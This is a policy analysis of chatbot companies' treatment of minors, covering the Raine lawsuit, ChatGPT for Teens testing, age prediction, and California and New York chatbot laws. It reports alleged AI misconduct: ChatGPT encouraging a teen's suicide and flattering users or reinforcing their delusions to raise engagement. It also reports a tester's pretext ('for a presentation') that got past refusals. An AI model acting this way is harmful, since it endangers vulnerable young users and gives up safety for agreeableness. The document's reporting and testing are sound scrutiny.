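Meta made a similar decision about the AI characters on its apps. In October 2025 it announced a redesign that would let parents turn off their children's private chats with the characters, block particular characters and see what topics came up, though not the full conversations (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026, before these controls were available, Meta said it would stop teenagers from using the characters at all "until the updated experience is ready".

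WTOP's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* reports that the pause covers users whose stated birth date makes them under 18, and users who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software flags as suspected teenagers. The planned replacement will keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies, according to Diallo's *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (2026). Character.AI had redesigned its service before it excluded minors, whereas Meta excluded them first and promised to release a redesigned version later.

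Meta also acted without a statute requiring it to, and its timing again suggests legal pressure. A trial in Los Angeles over its apps' harms to children was due to begin the following week, and another in New Mexico soon after. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its chatbots out of the New Mexico case, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The FTC and the Texas attorney general were also investigating the company. Bad publicity may have contributed too, as it probably did when Instagram blocked minors from AI Studio, its collection of user-made chatbots. That block was in place by the day 404 Media published an investigation into therapy chatbots there that invented their credentials.

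Meta lost much less from the pause than Character.AI could have lost from the ban, because the characters were a small addition to apps that teenagers already used for other reasons. Teenagers also kept access to Meta's general AI assistant, so those who had been confiding in a character could turn to the assistant without leaving Meta's apps. There seem to be no public figures on how many did.

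## General chatbots: a version for teenagers or adults only

General-purpose chatbots, which help with many kinds of tasks, have faced much the same pressure as companion chatbots, but their makers have responded in different ways. OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, Google opened Gemini to supervised children under 13, and Anthropic limits Claude to adults. Attorneys general from 44 states sent all three companies a letter warning them about chatbots' sexual conversations with children, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI*.

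### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's response

On 26 August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they sought mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. Parental consent and controls make sense only if minors can still use ChatGPT, so the family was asking for a redesign rather than a ban on minors.

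The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges both negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI therefore could not defeat the whole case just by proving that it took reasonable care, although the family would still have to show that the product was defective to win on strict liability.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company pointed to its terms of service, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent (Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*). Social networks had similarly blamed children for getting around age limits that the networks barely enforced.

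OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as its memory of past chats, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but cannot read the conversations.

The company later added rules for under-18s to its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. With a minor, ChatGPT should not claim to be conscious, suggest that it has feelings for the user, or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic.

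In August 2026 OpenAI combined these measures with new ones in ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders to take breaks, alerts to parents about eating disorders, and a Study Mode that guides students through a problem instead of just giving the answer. This version is a set of features and filters that ChatGPT turns on for some accounts, so its protections depend on identifying which accounts belong to teenagers.

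### How ChatGPT estimates age

Users who say they are between 13 and 17 go straight into the teenage version. OpenAI uses software to look for minors among the rest. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software considers the general topics people discuss, when and how they use ChatGPT, and how long they have had an account. A 15-year-old who registered as 25 but asks for help with algebra homework every afternoon might therefore end up in the teenage version.

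OpenAI said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would default to a safer experience when unsure of someone's age. It has since explained that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Fried (2026) reported in *Not safe for kids* that users get some extra protection until then, but less than in the teenage version.

If the software mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult keeps the account and can have the restrictions removed by submitting a live selfie or an identity document, or in some countries both. Persona, a company that Character.AI also uses, checks these, deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

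The opposite mistake, wrongly moving a teenager to the adult version of ChatGPT, is harder to fix. Only the teenager, not a parent, can verify the teenager's age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A 16-year-old who prefers the adult version has little reason to verify theirs.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that the software classified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. According to The Decoder, about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. The software may have improved since then. It also misclassifies adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in the teenage version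 and worried that proving their age would invade their privacy.

OpenAI can misclassify fewer minors as adults by misclassifying more adults as minors, or the reverse. In a group of 1,000 users that includes 100 minors, roughly ChatGPT's proportion, 12 minors would get the adult version at the reported error rate. If more cautious software missed only 4 minors but wrongly flagged 15 percent of adults instead of 5 percent (these three figures are invented), it would protect 8 more minors, but 90 more adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions.

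OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it believes are under 18, which gives it another reason to avoid flagging too many users as minors. YouTube creators had a similar incentive to leave the "made for kids" label off their videos. There is no evidence that advertising has influenced how OpenAI set up its software, and the threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to flag more users.

Errors in classifying users by age also matter more as the differences between the two versions increase. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would produce erotic content, and its council of wellbeing experts unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. The company postponed the launch. If it had gone ahead, a minor wrongly classified as an adult could have been worse off than before OpenAI had separate versions.

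### What testers found

For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They collected 1,200 responses to 60 prompts and judged more than half dangerous. Telling ChatGPT that a request was "for a presentation" could be enough to overcome a refusal, according to Altiorem's summary, *Fake friend*. The chatbot also often gave helpful information such as a crisis hotline (PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*). The study predates OpenAI's parental controls, so it provides a baseline, but later tests used different prompts and standards.

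*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, makes a more direct comparison. Researchers tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, they checked that the accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts again. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The table compares OpenAI's description of the product with the institute's findings, including some that Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. OpenAI's replies come mostly from Fried.

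| Feature | What OpenAI says it built | What testers found | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | ChatGPT should not take part | It refused | None needed |
| Crisis support | ChatGPT points teenagers to help offline | It named a hotline in 23% of replies where one was warranted, down from 33% | Its own data show more hotline information reaching under-18s |
| Parental alerts | Parents hear about some high-risk situations | No alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts | Linking accounts can take several hours |
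| Emotional dependence | ChatGPT should not encourage it | Conversations about friendship did not improve | Not reported |
| Study Hours | Study Mode is on by default at set times | Deleting a prefix from the prompt turned it off | The flexibility is deliberate |
| Age prediction | Suspected minors move to the teenage version | No adult account moved after about 1,000 teenage-sounding prompts in a week | A prediction can take two weeks |

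The results for crisis support were mixed. ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before, but referred them to a medical or mental health professional less often (58 percent of the time, down from 68). Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media concluded that the new version behaved much like the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

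These declines do not prove that ChatGPT for Teens made the chatbot worse. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at about the same time, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different days. OpenAI's reply is also inconclusive. Even if each chatbot response is less likely to include hotline information, teenagers could be seeing more of it because more of them are using ChatGPT or because age prediction has identified more of them.

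OpenAI has a better answer on age prediction, because the testers waited one week and the company says a prediction can take two. But the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this while still treating them as adults. Two weeks is also a long time if a child is in danger. Fowler says some of the failures to alert parents came long after the accounts should have finished linking. The testers received four alerts, but only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. A parent may hear nothing the first time a teenager mentions suicide.

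When ChatGPT for Teens launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* called separate versions for minors "the right direction". The institute later rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to bar them until it could show that the protections worked. The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) had argued a year earlier that OpenAI should not aim ChatGPT at minors until someone had proved it safe for them.

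A ban on under-18s would depend on the same age checks that the institute had just found inadequate. The testers who registered as adults would have kept using the adult version, while teenagers who gave their real age would have lost all access. Fowler recognised part of this problem and wanted OpenAI either to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger checks before giving anyone access.

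### Supervised access to Gemini

In 2025 Google began letting even children under 13 use Gemini, through accounts that their parents supervise with Family Link, Google's parental control service. Parents can turn Gemini off. This arrangement makes it easier to comply with COPPA, because Google knows the child's age and already has a parent to ask for consent. A child therefore has less reason to lie about her age than she did on Facebook.

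Supervision does not make the chatbot's answers safe. Common Sense Media (2025) and researchers at Stanford Medicine tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and concluded that all four were unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had got better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they consistently failed to recognise common mental health conditions. The test was about teenagers, so it does not show how Gemini responds to a nine-year-old.

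### Anthropic's adults-only rule

Anthropic requires users of Claude to be at least 18. Some US states have begun to require app stores to verify users' ages and share the results with app developers. If the store identifies someone as a minor, Claude's mobile app blocks them from signing in or creating an account, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. A teenager in one of these states might still be able to use Claude in a web browser, which does not involve an app store. Anthropic has also been working on ways to detect and disable minors' accounts.

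Since July 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to ask users of its consumer plans to verify their age or identity. Yoti handles the age checks and Persona the identity checks, according to SQ Magazine. TechCrunch (2026) reported an Anthropic employee's statement that the change affected only a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The identity checks may have little to do with minors. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggested that Anthropic wanted to restore access to its most advanced models, which the US government had barred foreigners from using.

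Claude's age limit is therefore more than a formality in some places, but most users still do not have to prove their age. There seem to be no public estimates of how many minors use Claude. Minors who use it have a reason to hide their age, whereas a teenager who admits to being 15 can keep using ChatGPT.

Anthropic also allows minors to use Claude through other companies' products. A 14-year-old cannot have a Claude account but could use a tutoring app built on the same model. Anthropic says that organisations whose products let minors interact directly with its models should add safeguards, such as age verification. It argues that these organisations know best how their users will behave. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has additional guidelines for products serving minors.

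The rule excludes minors from Anthropic's own app but not from its models. This could work well if a tutoring company limits its chatbot to schoolwork and knows its pupils' ages. It could also leave children's safety to a small developer with less money and expertise than Anthropic. The outcome depends largely on how Anthropic enforces its guidelines.

### Which providers the states sued

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They filed separately in their own state courts, but the lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

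The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people will trust it and use it more. They allege that it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders to make the product safer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported.

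OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens less than two months before the states sued, so the redesign did not prevent a lawsuit. In one respect it may have increased the risk. The states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. A company that advertises a safer version for teenagers makes more promises that it can fail to keep. If an alert does not reach a parent, the parent can complain both that the chatbot was dangerous and that the company had promised an alert.

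The eight states did not sue Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that its age limit protects it. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and the states' complaints cover harm to adults as well as minors. A state looking for a case with many victims would probably have started with OpenAI regardless of Anthropic's age limit.

Excluding minors does not remove liability for earlier conduct, just as withdrawing from Britain did not remove it for Imgur. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, about six weeks after the company ended open-ended chat for under-18s. The state accused it of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

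A provider with an adults-only rule may have a stronger legal defense if a minor who lied about her age is harmed. It can argue that it never offered her the product, much as OpenAI cited its terms against the Raines. Her family could reply that the provider knew such rules did not work and had better checks available. If courts accept the provider's argument, every chatbot company will have more reason to ban minors without enforcing the ban. If courts reject it, companies will have to make their age checks work or make the product safer for minors who get past them.

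Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a court to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's terms bar children that young, and its teenage version starts at 13. A company can therefore redesign its service for teenagers and still face a claim that it doesn't actually keep younger children out.

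### Why the companies chose differently

The companies' businesses probably explain much of the difference, although this is an inference and the companies have not said so. If ChatGPT barred its 100 million underage users, it would lose about a tenth of its audience. These users bring in little money now, because OpenAI does not show them advertisements, but many will soon be adults who can pay. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and software developers, so it gives up much less by excluding teenagers. It would also have to spend heavily on a version for them.

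Google had less to build than either company because it already ran supervised accounts for children, each linked to a parent, before it added Gemini to them. Admitting children therefore probably cost Google less than it would cost Anthropic, which would first have to create such accounts.

Schools give OpenAI and Google another reason to keep serving minors. A company would find it hard to persuade teachers to rely on its chatbot while telling them it is unsuitable for their pupils. OpenAI offers school districts a separate product, ChatGPT for Teachers, and promotes the teenage version for learning outside the classroom. Success with either product could help sell the other, though OpenAI has not said that school contracts influenced its decision to keep serving minors.

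A general-purpose chatbot is also easier to redesign than a companion. ChatGPT can refuse romantic role-play and still help with algebra, whereas Character.AI lost its main attraction when it ended open-ended chat for teenagers. But a teenager can start confiding in a homework assistant without changing apps. The title of the Raine family's press release described such a progression, from homework help to planning a suicide. OpenAI can't make ChatGPT safe for teenagers just by removing companion-like features, because a lonely user can treat the chatbot as a companion through ordinary conversation.

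## The chatbot laws of California and New York

Whether a chatbot company can keep serving minors depends partly on how close to perfect the law requires its chatbot to be. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that nearly required perfection, and the governor vetoed it because he feared it would cut minors off from chatbots. The state then adopted a law that mostly requires reasonable precautions. New York has since returned to flat prohibitions, but on particular features rather than on the chatbot itself.

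### California's vetoed bill

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors. These included encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations, and prioritizing validating a child's beliefs over accuracy or safety.

A company can make harmful replies rare, but it can hardly rule them out, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If minors have 100 million conversations a year with a chatbot and one in a million goes badly wrong, the company can expect about 100 harmful conversations a year. It can also foresee them, because its own tests will have revealed the error rate. The bill's standard was whether the chatbot was foreseeably capable of harm, however hard the company had tried to prevent it, so the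 only sure way to comply was to bar minors. A court might have read "foreseeably" more generously and accepted a chatbot that had passed thorough testing, but few companies would have wanted to risk a court case to find out.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent". But he argued that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them away from it, and promised to work on another bill the following year. A supporter of AB 1064 could reply that a company should not serve minors if it can do so only by accepting some conversations that encourage suicide.

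Newsom signed a milder bill instead, SB 243. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, and companies must start filing annual reports in July 2027. The law requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For minors, companies must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take breaks, and prevent sexually explicit material, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

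These duties cost little, so SB 243 gave companies hardly any reason to exclude minors. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors about two weeks after Newsom signed the law, even though the law would have let it keep its teenage users. But the duties towards minors applied only to users the company knew were minors, so, as with COPPA, a company could avoid them by not finding out its users' ages.

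### What Adam's Law requires

The bill Newsom had promised became SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Its authors were Bauer-Kahan, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243 (the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*). SB 1119 replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a longer list, and requires companies either to determine users' ages or to extend the protections to everyone.

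A company that admits minors must assess the risk of four kinds of harm before each new or substantially changed chatbot goes out:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The company has to summarise its test results for each kind, explain its methods, and justify any decision to rely only on public benchmarks. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found. One assessment can cover several similar chatbots.

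The first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot comes out later. Further audits are due every two years, and before any substantial update that the company's own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The company posts a short summary on its website and sends a summary to the attorney general, who can demand the full report for cause.

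Only a parent can change the default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account to hers cannot lift them. The chatbot's memory of past conversations is also off by default, though the law allows some flexibility for users 16 and over if the company has effective safeguards. The law requires companies to let parents switch off access entirely for children under 16, but not for older teenagers.

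A company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. It may not alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child when it sends an alert. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

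### How the bill became milder

Drafts of SB 1119 reproduced by CalMatters included a general duty to ensure that a companion chatbot did "not pose an unreasonable risk" of harm to minors. The signed law does not include this duty.

An unreasonable-risk standard is easier to meet than AB 1064's because it accepts that some risk will remain. A company could cite the benefits of its chatbot and the safeguards it had chosen. But the duty was open-ended, so a jury could have found a company in breach even if it had met every specific requirement in the law. The final version keeps the specific requirements and requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot reply, such as claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from taking breaks.

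Lawmakers also reduced the burden on providers that keep serving minors. They removed punitive damages, a 12-hour deadline for notifying parents, and a default setting that would have stopped children from giving the chatbot standing instructions. Audit reports no longer go to the attorney general automatically. A child can still sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

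The right to sue under Adam's Law still gives companies one reason to exclude minors, because it covers only breaches of duties that apply to companies that admit them. If a 15-year-old gets past the age check of an adults-only chatbot and comes to harm, her family cannot sue under Adam's Law. The family can still bring an ordinary liability claim, because Adam's Law does not replace other remedies, and public prosecutors can seek penalties if the age check did not meet the legal requirements.

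A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the March draft unless lawmakers amended it. *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) objected that some duties applied to "users", a term the draft did not define, so a children's safety bill might regulate chatbots for adults too. A later draft changed the risk assessment to cover harm to "child users", which met part of the objection.

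OpenAI supported the bill and had good commercial reasons to. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens by the time Newsom signed, so it had already paid much of the cost of redesign, while competitors that wanted to admit teenagers would still have to pay. A law that accepts reasonable measures also suits a company whose safeguards sometimes fail, as those of ChatGPT for Teens did in testing.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

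New York already had a law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much broader one, S9051B. The legislature had passed it unanimously in June, and its sponsors developed it with Attorney General Letitia James, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for the bill.

The law's definition of "AI companion" covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini seem to fit. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no court or regulator has yet applied the definition to a particular product.

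The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. Seven of them concern how a chatbot presents itself and talks to the user:

- suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
- deceiving minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- giving what it presents as personal opinions, or making emotional appeals
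- flattering the user
- raising the user's emotions unprompted
- using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago

Another four concern more obvious dangers: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; producing sexually explicit material; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; and putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety rules. A final item lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

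Read literally, some of these prohibitions would rule out harmless uses. A chatbot could not play Juliet for a 16-year-old rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet*, or a waiter for a beginner practising Spanish, because Juliet and the waiter are human characters. It could not tell a teenager which of two poems it preferred, even if she asked.

The memory rule can also bar a chatbot from using information less than 12 hours old. If a pupil tells a tutoring chatbot that she has dyslexia, closes it, and returns an hour later, the chatbot must not use what she said. However, the rule covers only information from the user, so a teacher could enter the same fact for her. California's restriction on memory exempts preferences such as educational settings.

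### Why New York's law affects adults

A company may provide the unsafe features to a user only if it does not actually know that the user is under 18 and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. It therefore cannot give these features to anyone whose age it has not checked.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, which represents employers in New York, argued that these conditions contradict each other because an actual-knowledge standard normally spares companies from checking ages. But the two conditions can work together. The check prevents a company from benefiting from not knowing a user's age, while the actual-knowledge standard protects a company that checked properly but got the age wrong. If a 15-year-old passes a sound age check as an adult, the company has not broken the law unless it learns her real age.

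Until the state has detailed rules in force, a company can choose its own method of checking age if the method reasonably guards against circumvention. It can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. The company must offer more than one method, including one that does not depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information immediately after the check.

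Chatbots used within a business are exempt. So are those offered solely for customer service, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if they cannot respond on any other topic. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so it would not qualify. A tutoring chatbot that could discuss only algebra might qualify, although the law has no exemption for education and does not specify whether tutoring counts as technical assistance.

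Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

### When New York's law takes effect

The New York law's text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, nine weeks after Hochul signed it. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reported the same date, but Bot Mutiny noted a news report that gave 1 June. Hochul also issued an approval memo, which New York governors sometimes use to record changes agreed with the legislature. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), the governor can negotiate such changes through "chapter amendments", which lawmakers pass later. The start date and some details could therefore still change.

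### Reasonable measures and flat prohibitions

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, described California's law as a system of safety governance and New York's as a set of broad prohibitions (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

| | California (Adam's Law) | New York (S9051B) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companion chatbots | Nearly all conversational generative AI |
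| Standard for replies | Reasonable measures to prevent them | Prohibition |
| Praise | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | No flattery |
| Opinions | No rule | None presented as the chatbot's own |
| Relationships | No romantic interest or claim to a special understanding | No personal or professional relationship |
| Can a parent relax the rules? | Yes, for memory, notifications and time limits | No |
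| Assessments and audits | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 (negligent) or $15,000 (intentional) per affected child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors and harmed children | The attorney general |

California makes admitting minors expensive because a company must pay for assessments, parental controls and audits. But a company that takes reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from flattering children has met its duty even if the chatbot occasionally does so. New York requires no paperwork. A company whose chatbot has none of the twelve features can admit minors without checking anyone's age or hiring an auditor, but it may have to pay for each failure.

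The strictness of New York's law will depend on what counts as a violation. The law prohibits "design features" that produce the listed replies "at any point" in an interaction. A company could argue that a chatbot built to avoid flattery does not have a flattery feature just because it gives one flattering reply. The attorney general could answer that "at any point" covers a single reply. For 1,000 minors who each receive one flattering message, the maximum penalty is $25,000 if the whole feature counts as one violation and $25 million if each message counts separately.

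In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Gluck said the law left unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations to settle this. New York's law would be much closer to California's if the regulations did not treat rare failures as violations when a company had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

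### A homework assistant that gives praise

The Business Council warned that an AI tutor could break New York's law by telling a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer." The law could treat this comment as a personal opinion and, if the work was poor, also as flattery. In California, such praise would probably be acceptable when deserved, even from a companion chatbot, because it would not be excessive.

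The company has three ways to respond. It can remove the feature for everyone, which means it does not have to check ages. The assistant would then say "All three steps are correct" instead, which tells the pupil more about her work but may encourage her less. Essays are harder because it is difficult to judge an argument without seeming to express an opinion, but the assistant could compare the essay with the teacher's marking criteria.

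The company could also run two versions: a plain one for minors and people who have not proved their age, and the ordinary one, which says "I think", for verified adults. Finally, it could bar minors. It would still have to check adults' ages before giving them the ordinary version, so barring minors would save it only the work of making the plain one.

The best choice depends on the service. In the invented examples below, three services each earn $10 million a year in New York. Making a restricted version costs $1 million and checking ages costs $0.5 million. One adult in five refuses an age check and uses the restricted version, or leaves if there is none.

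- The homework assistant earns $8 million from minors and $2 million from adults. Its restricted version keeps 95 percent of the revenue from the people who use it.
- The general-purpose chatbot earns $1 million from minors and $9 million from adults. Its restricted version keeps 70 percent.
- The companion chatbot has the same mix of users, but its restricted version keeps only 30 percent.

| What the company keeps, in $ million | Restricted for everyone | Two versions | Minors barred |
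|---|---|---|---|
| Homework assistant | **8.5** | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| General-purpose chatbot | 6.0 | **7.7** | 6.7 |
| Companion chatbot | 2.0 | 6.5 | **6.7** |

The homework assistant's provider would lose little by removing the compliments for everyone. The general-purpose chatbot's provider does best by offering two versions, and the companion's provider does slightly better by barring minors, because minors want the features it would have to remove.

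These figures exclude penalties for mistakes in the restricted version. For the general-purpose chatbot, offering two versions is worth $960,000 a year more than barring minors. If the attorney general counted each reply as a violation, 39 maximum penalties would cancel that advantage. She is unlikely to find and punish every accidental compliment, but a cautious company might bar minors to avoid the risk.

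### Is the New York law an effective ban?

The Business Council said the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology. The law's text does not support this as a general claim, because it prohibits certain features and companies can still offer minors a chatbot without them. A homework assistant is still useful with these restrictions. The claim is closer to the truth for companion chatbots, which lose most of what makes them companions if they cannot imply a relationship, ask how the user feels or remember yesterday's conversation, though supporters of the law would regard that loss as a success.

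The Business Council was also writing about an earlier draft. Several of its objections no longer apply, while others still do:

| Objection | Final law |
|---|---|
| Chatbots could not say "I" or "me" | Lawmakers removed this rule |
| Individuals could sue for punitive damages | Only the attorney general can sue |
| Model developers and cloud companies could be liable as "responsible parties" | The term remains in the definitions, but no other provision uses it |
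| The definition covers nearly every chatbot | Still true |
| Education has no exemption | Still true |
| Companies get no chance to correct a violation first | Still true |

After the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Hochul to veto it. CCIA (2026) predicted that the law would effectively eliminate adaptive AI tutoring, creative writing tools and special education tools that motivate pupils through emotional engagement. It also warned that minors might turn to foreign companion chatbots outside the reach of American law.

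The prediction about tutoring seems exaggerated. A tutoring chatbot can still adapt to a pupil's mistakes within a session. It could probably also remember that she has finished a chapter on fractions, unless a court decides that schoolwork is "personal to the user". A chatbot can help a teenager write a story without pretending to be one of its human characters. CCIA has a better case on special education, where warmth may be part of how a tool works and the tool may need to remember the pupil's disability.

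CCIA also quoted a version that prohibited "prioritizing" flattery over the user's safety. The final law is stricter on this point than the text CCIA criticised, because it prohibits flattery whether or not it endangers anyone.

CCIA proposed protecting only children under 13, as COPPA does, so that teenagers could keep full access to information. But that would have left out Adam Raine, who was 16, and Sewell Setzer, who was 14. Restricting fewer features for teenagers than for younger children would meet CCIA's concern about access while still protecting teenagers from chatbots that encourage self-harm.

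### The case for making companies choose

The law's supporters do not accept that the rules should be weakened to keep companies from withdrawing. State senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Gonzalez said AI companies had "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers", and Bores said the bill would protect children from "predatory AI algorithms". On this view, a company that cannot make its chatbot safe for children should not offer it to them, just as a toy maker that cannot remove a choking hazard should not sell the toy for infants.

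The comparison works well for sexual role-play or encouragement of suicide, where few people would defend the feature. It works less well for opinions and mild praise. If a company withdraws a useful tutor because it cannot guarantee that the tutor will never say "I think", pupils lose something valuable and gain very little safety. All twelve features carry the same maximum penalty, so the law gives a company no more reason to fear a conversation about suicide than a compliment, although a court or the attorney general can still choose a smaller penalty in minor cases.

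So far the public objections have come mainly from trade groups, and neither the Business Council nor CCIA named a company that planned to leave New York. The Business Council predicted that developers would restrict access to AI services there. That prediction is weak evidence of what they will do, because an industry opposing a bill has reason to threaten withdrawal. But companies have sometimes carried out such threats, as Aylo did when it blocked Pornhub in most states with age-verification laws. New York's law applies only when the user is physically in the state, so a chatbot company could avoid it by blocking users there. A large company would lose millions of adult users that way, so it is much more likely to offer a restricted version or ban minors.

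### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than either state by barring minors from AI companions altogether. It would also require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. As introduced, it defined an AI companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A company could therefore keep its young users only by offering them a product that didn't meet this definition. The ban probably wouldn't cover a homework assistant, but whether it covered a general-purpose chatbot would depend on what a court thought its makers had designed it to do.

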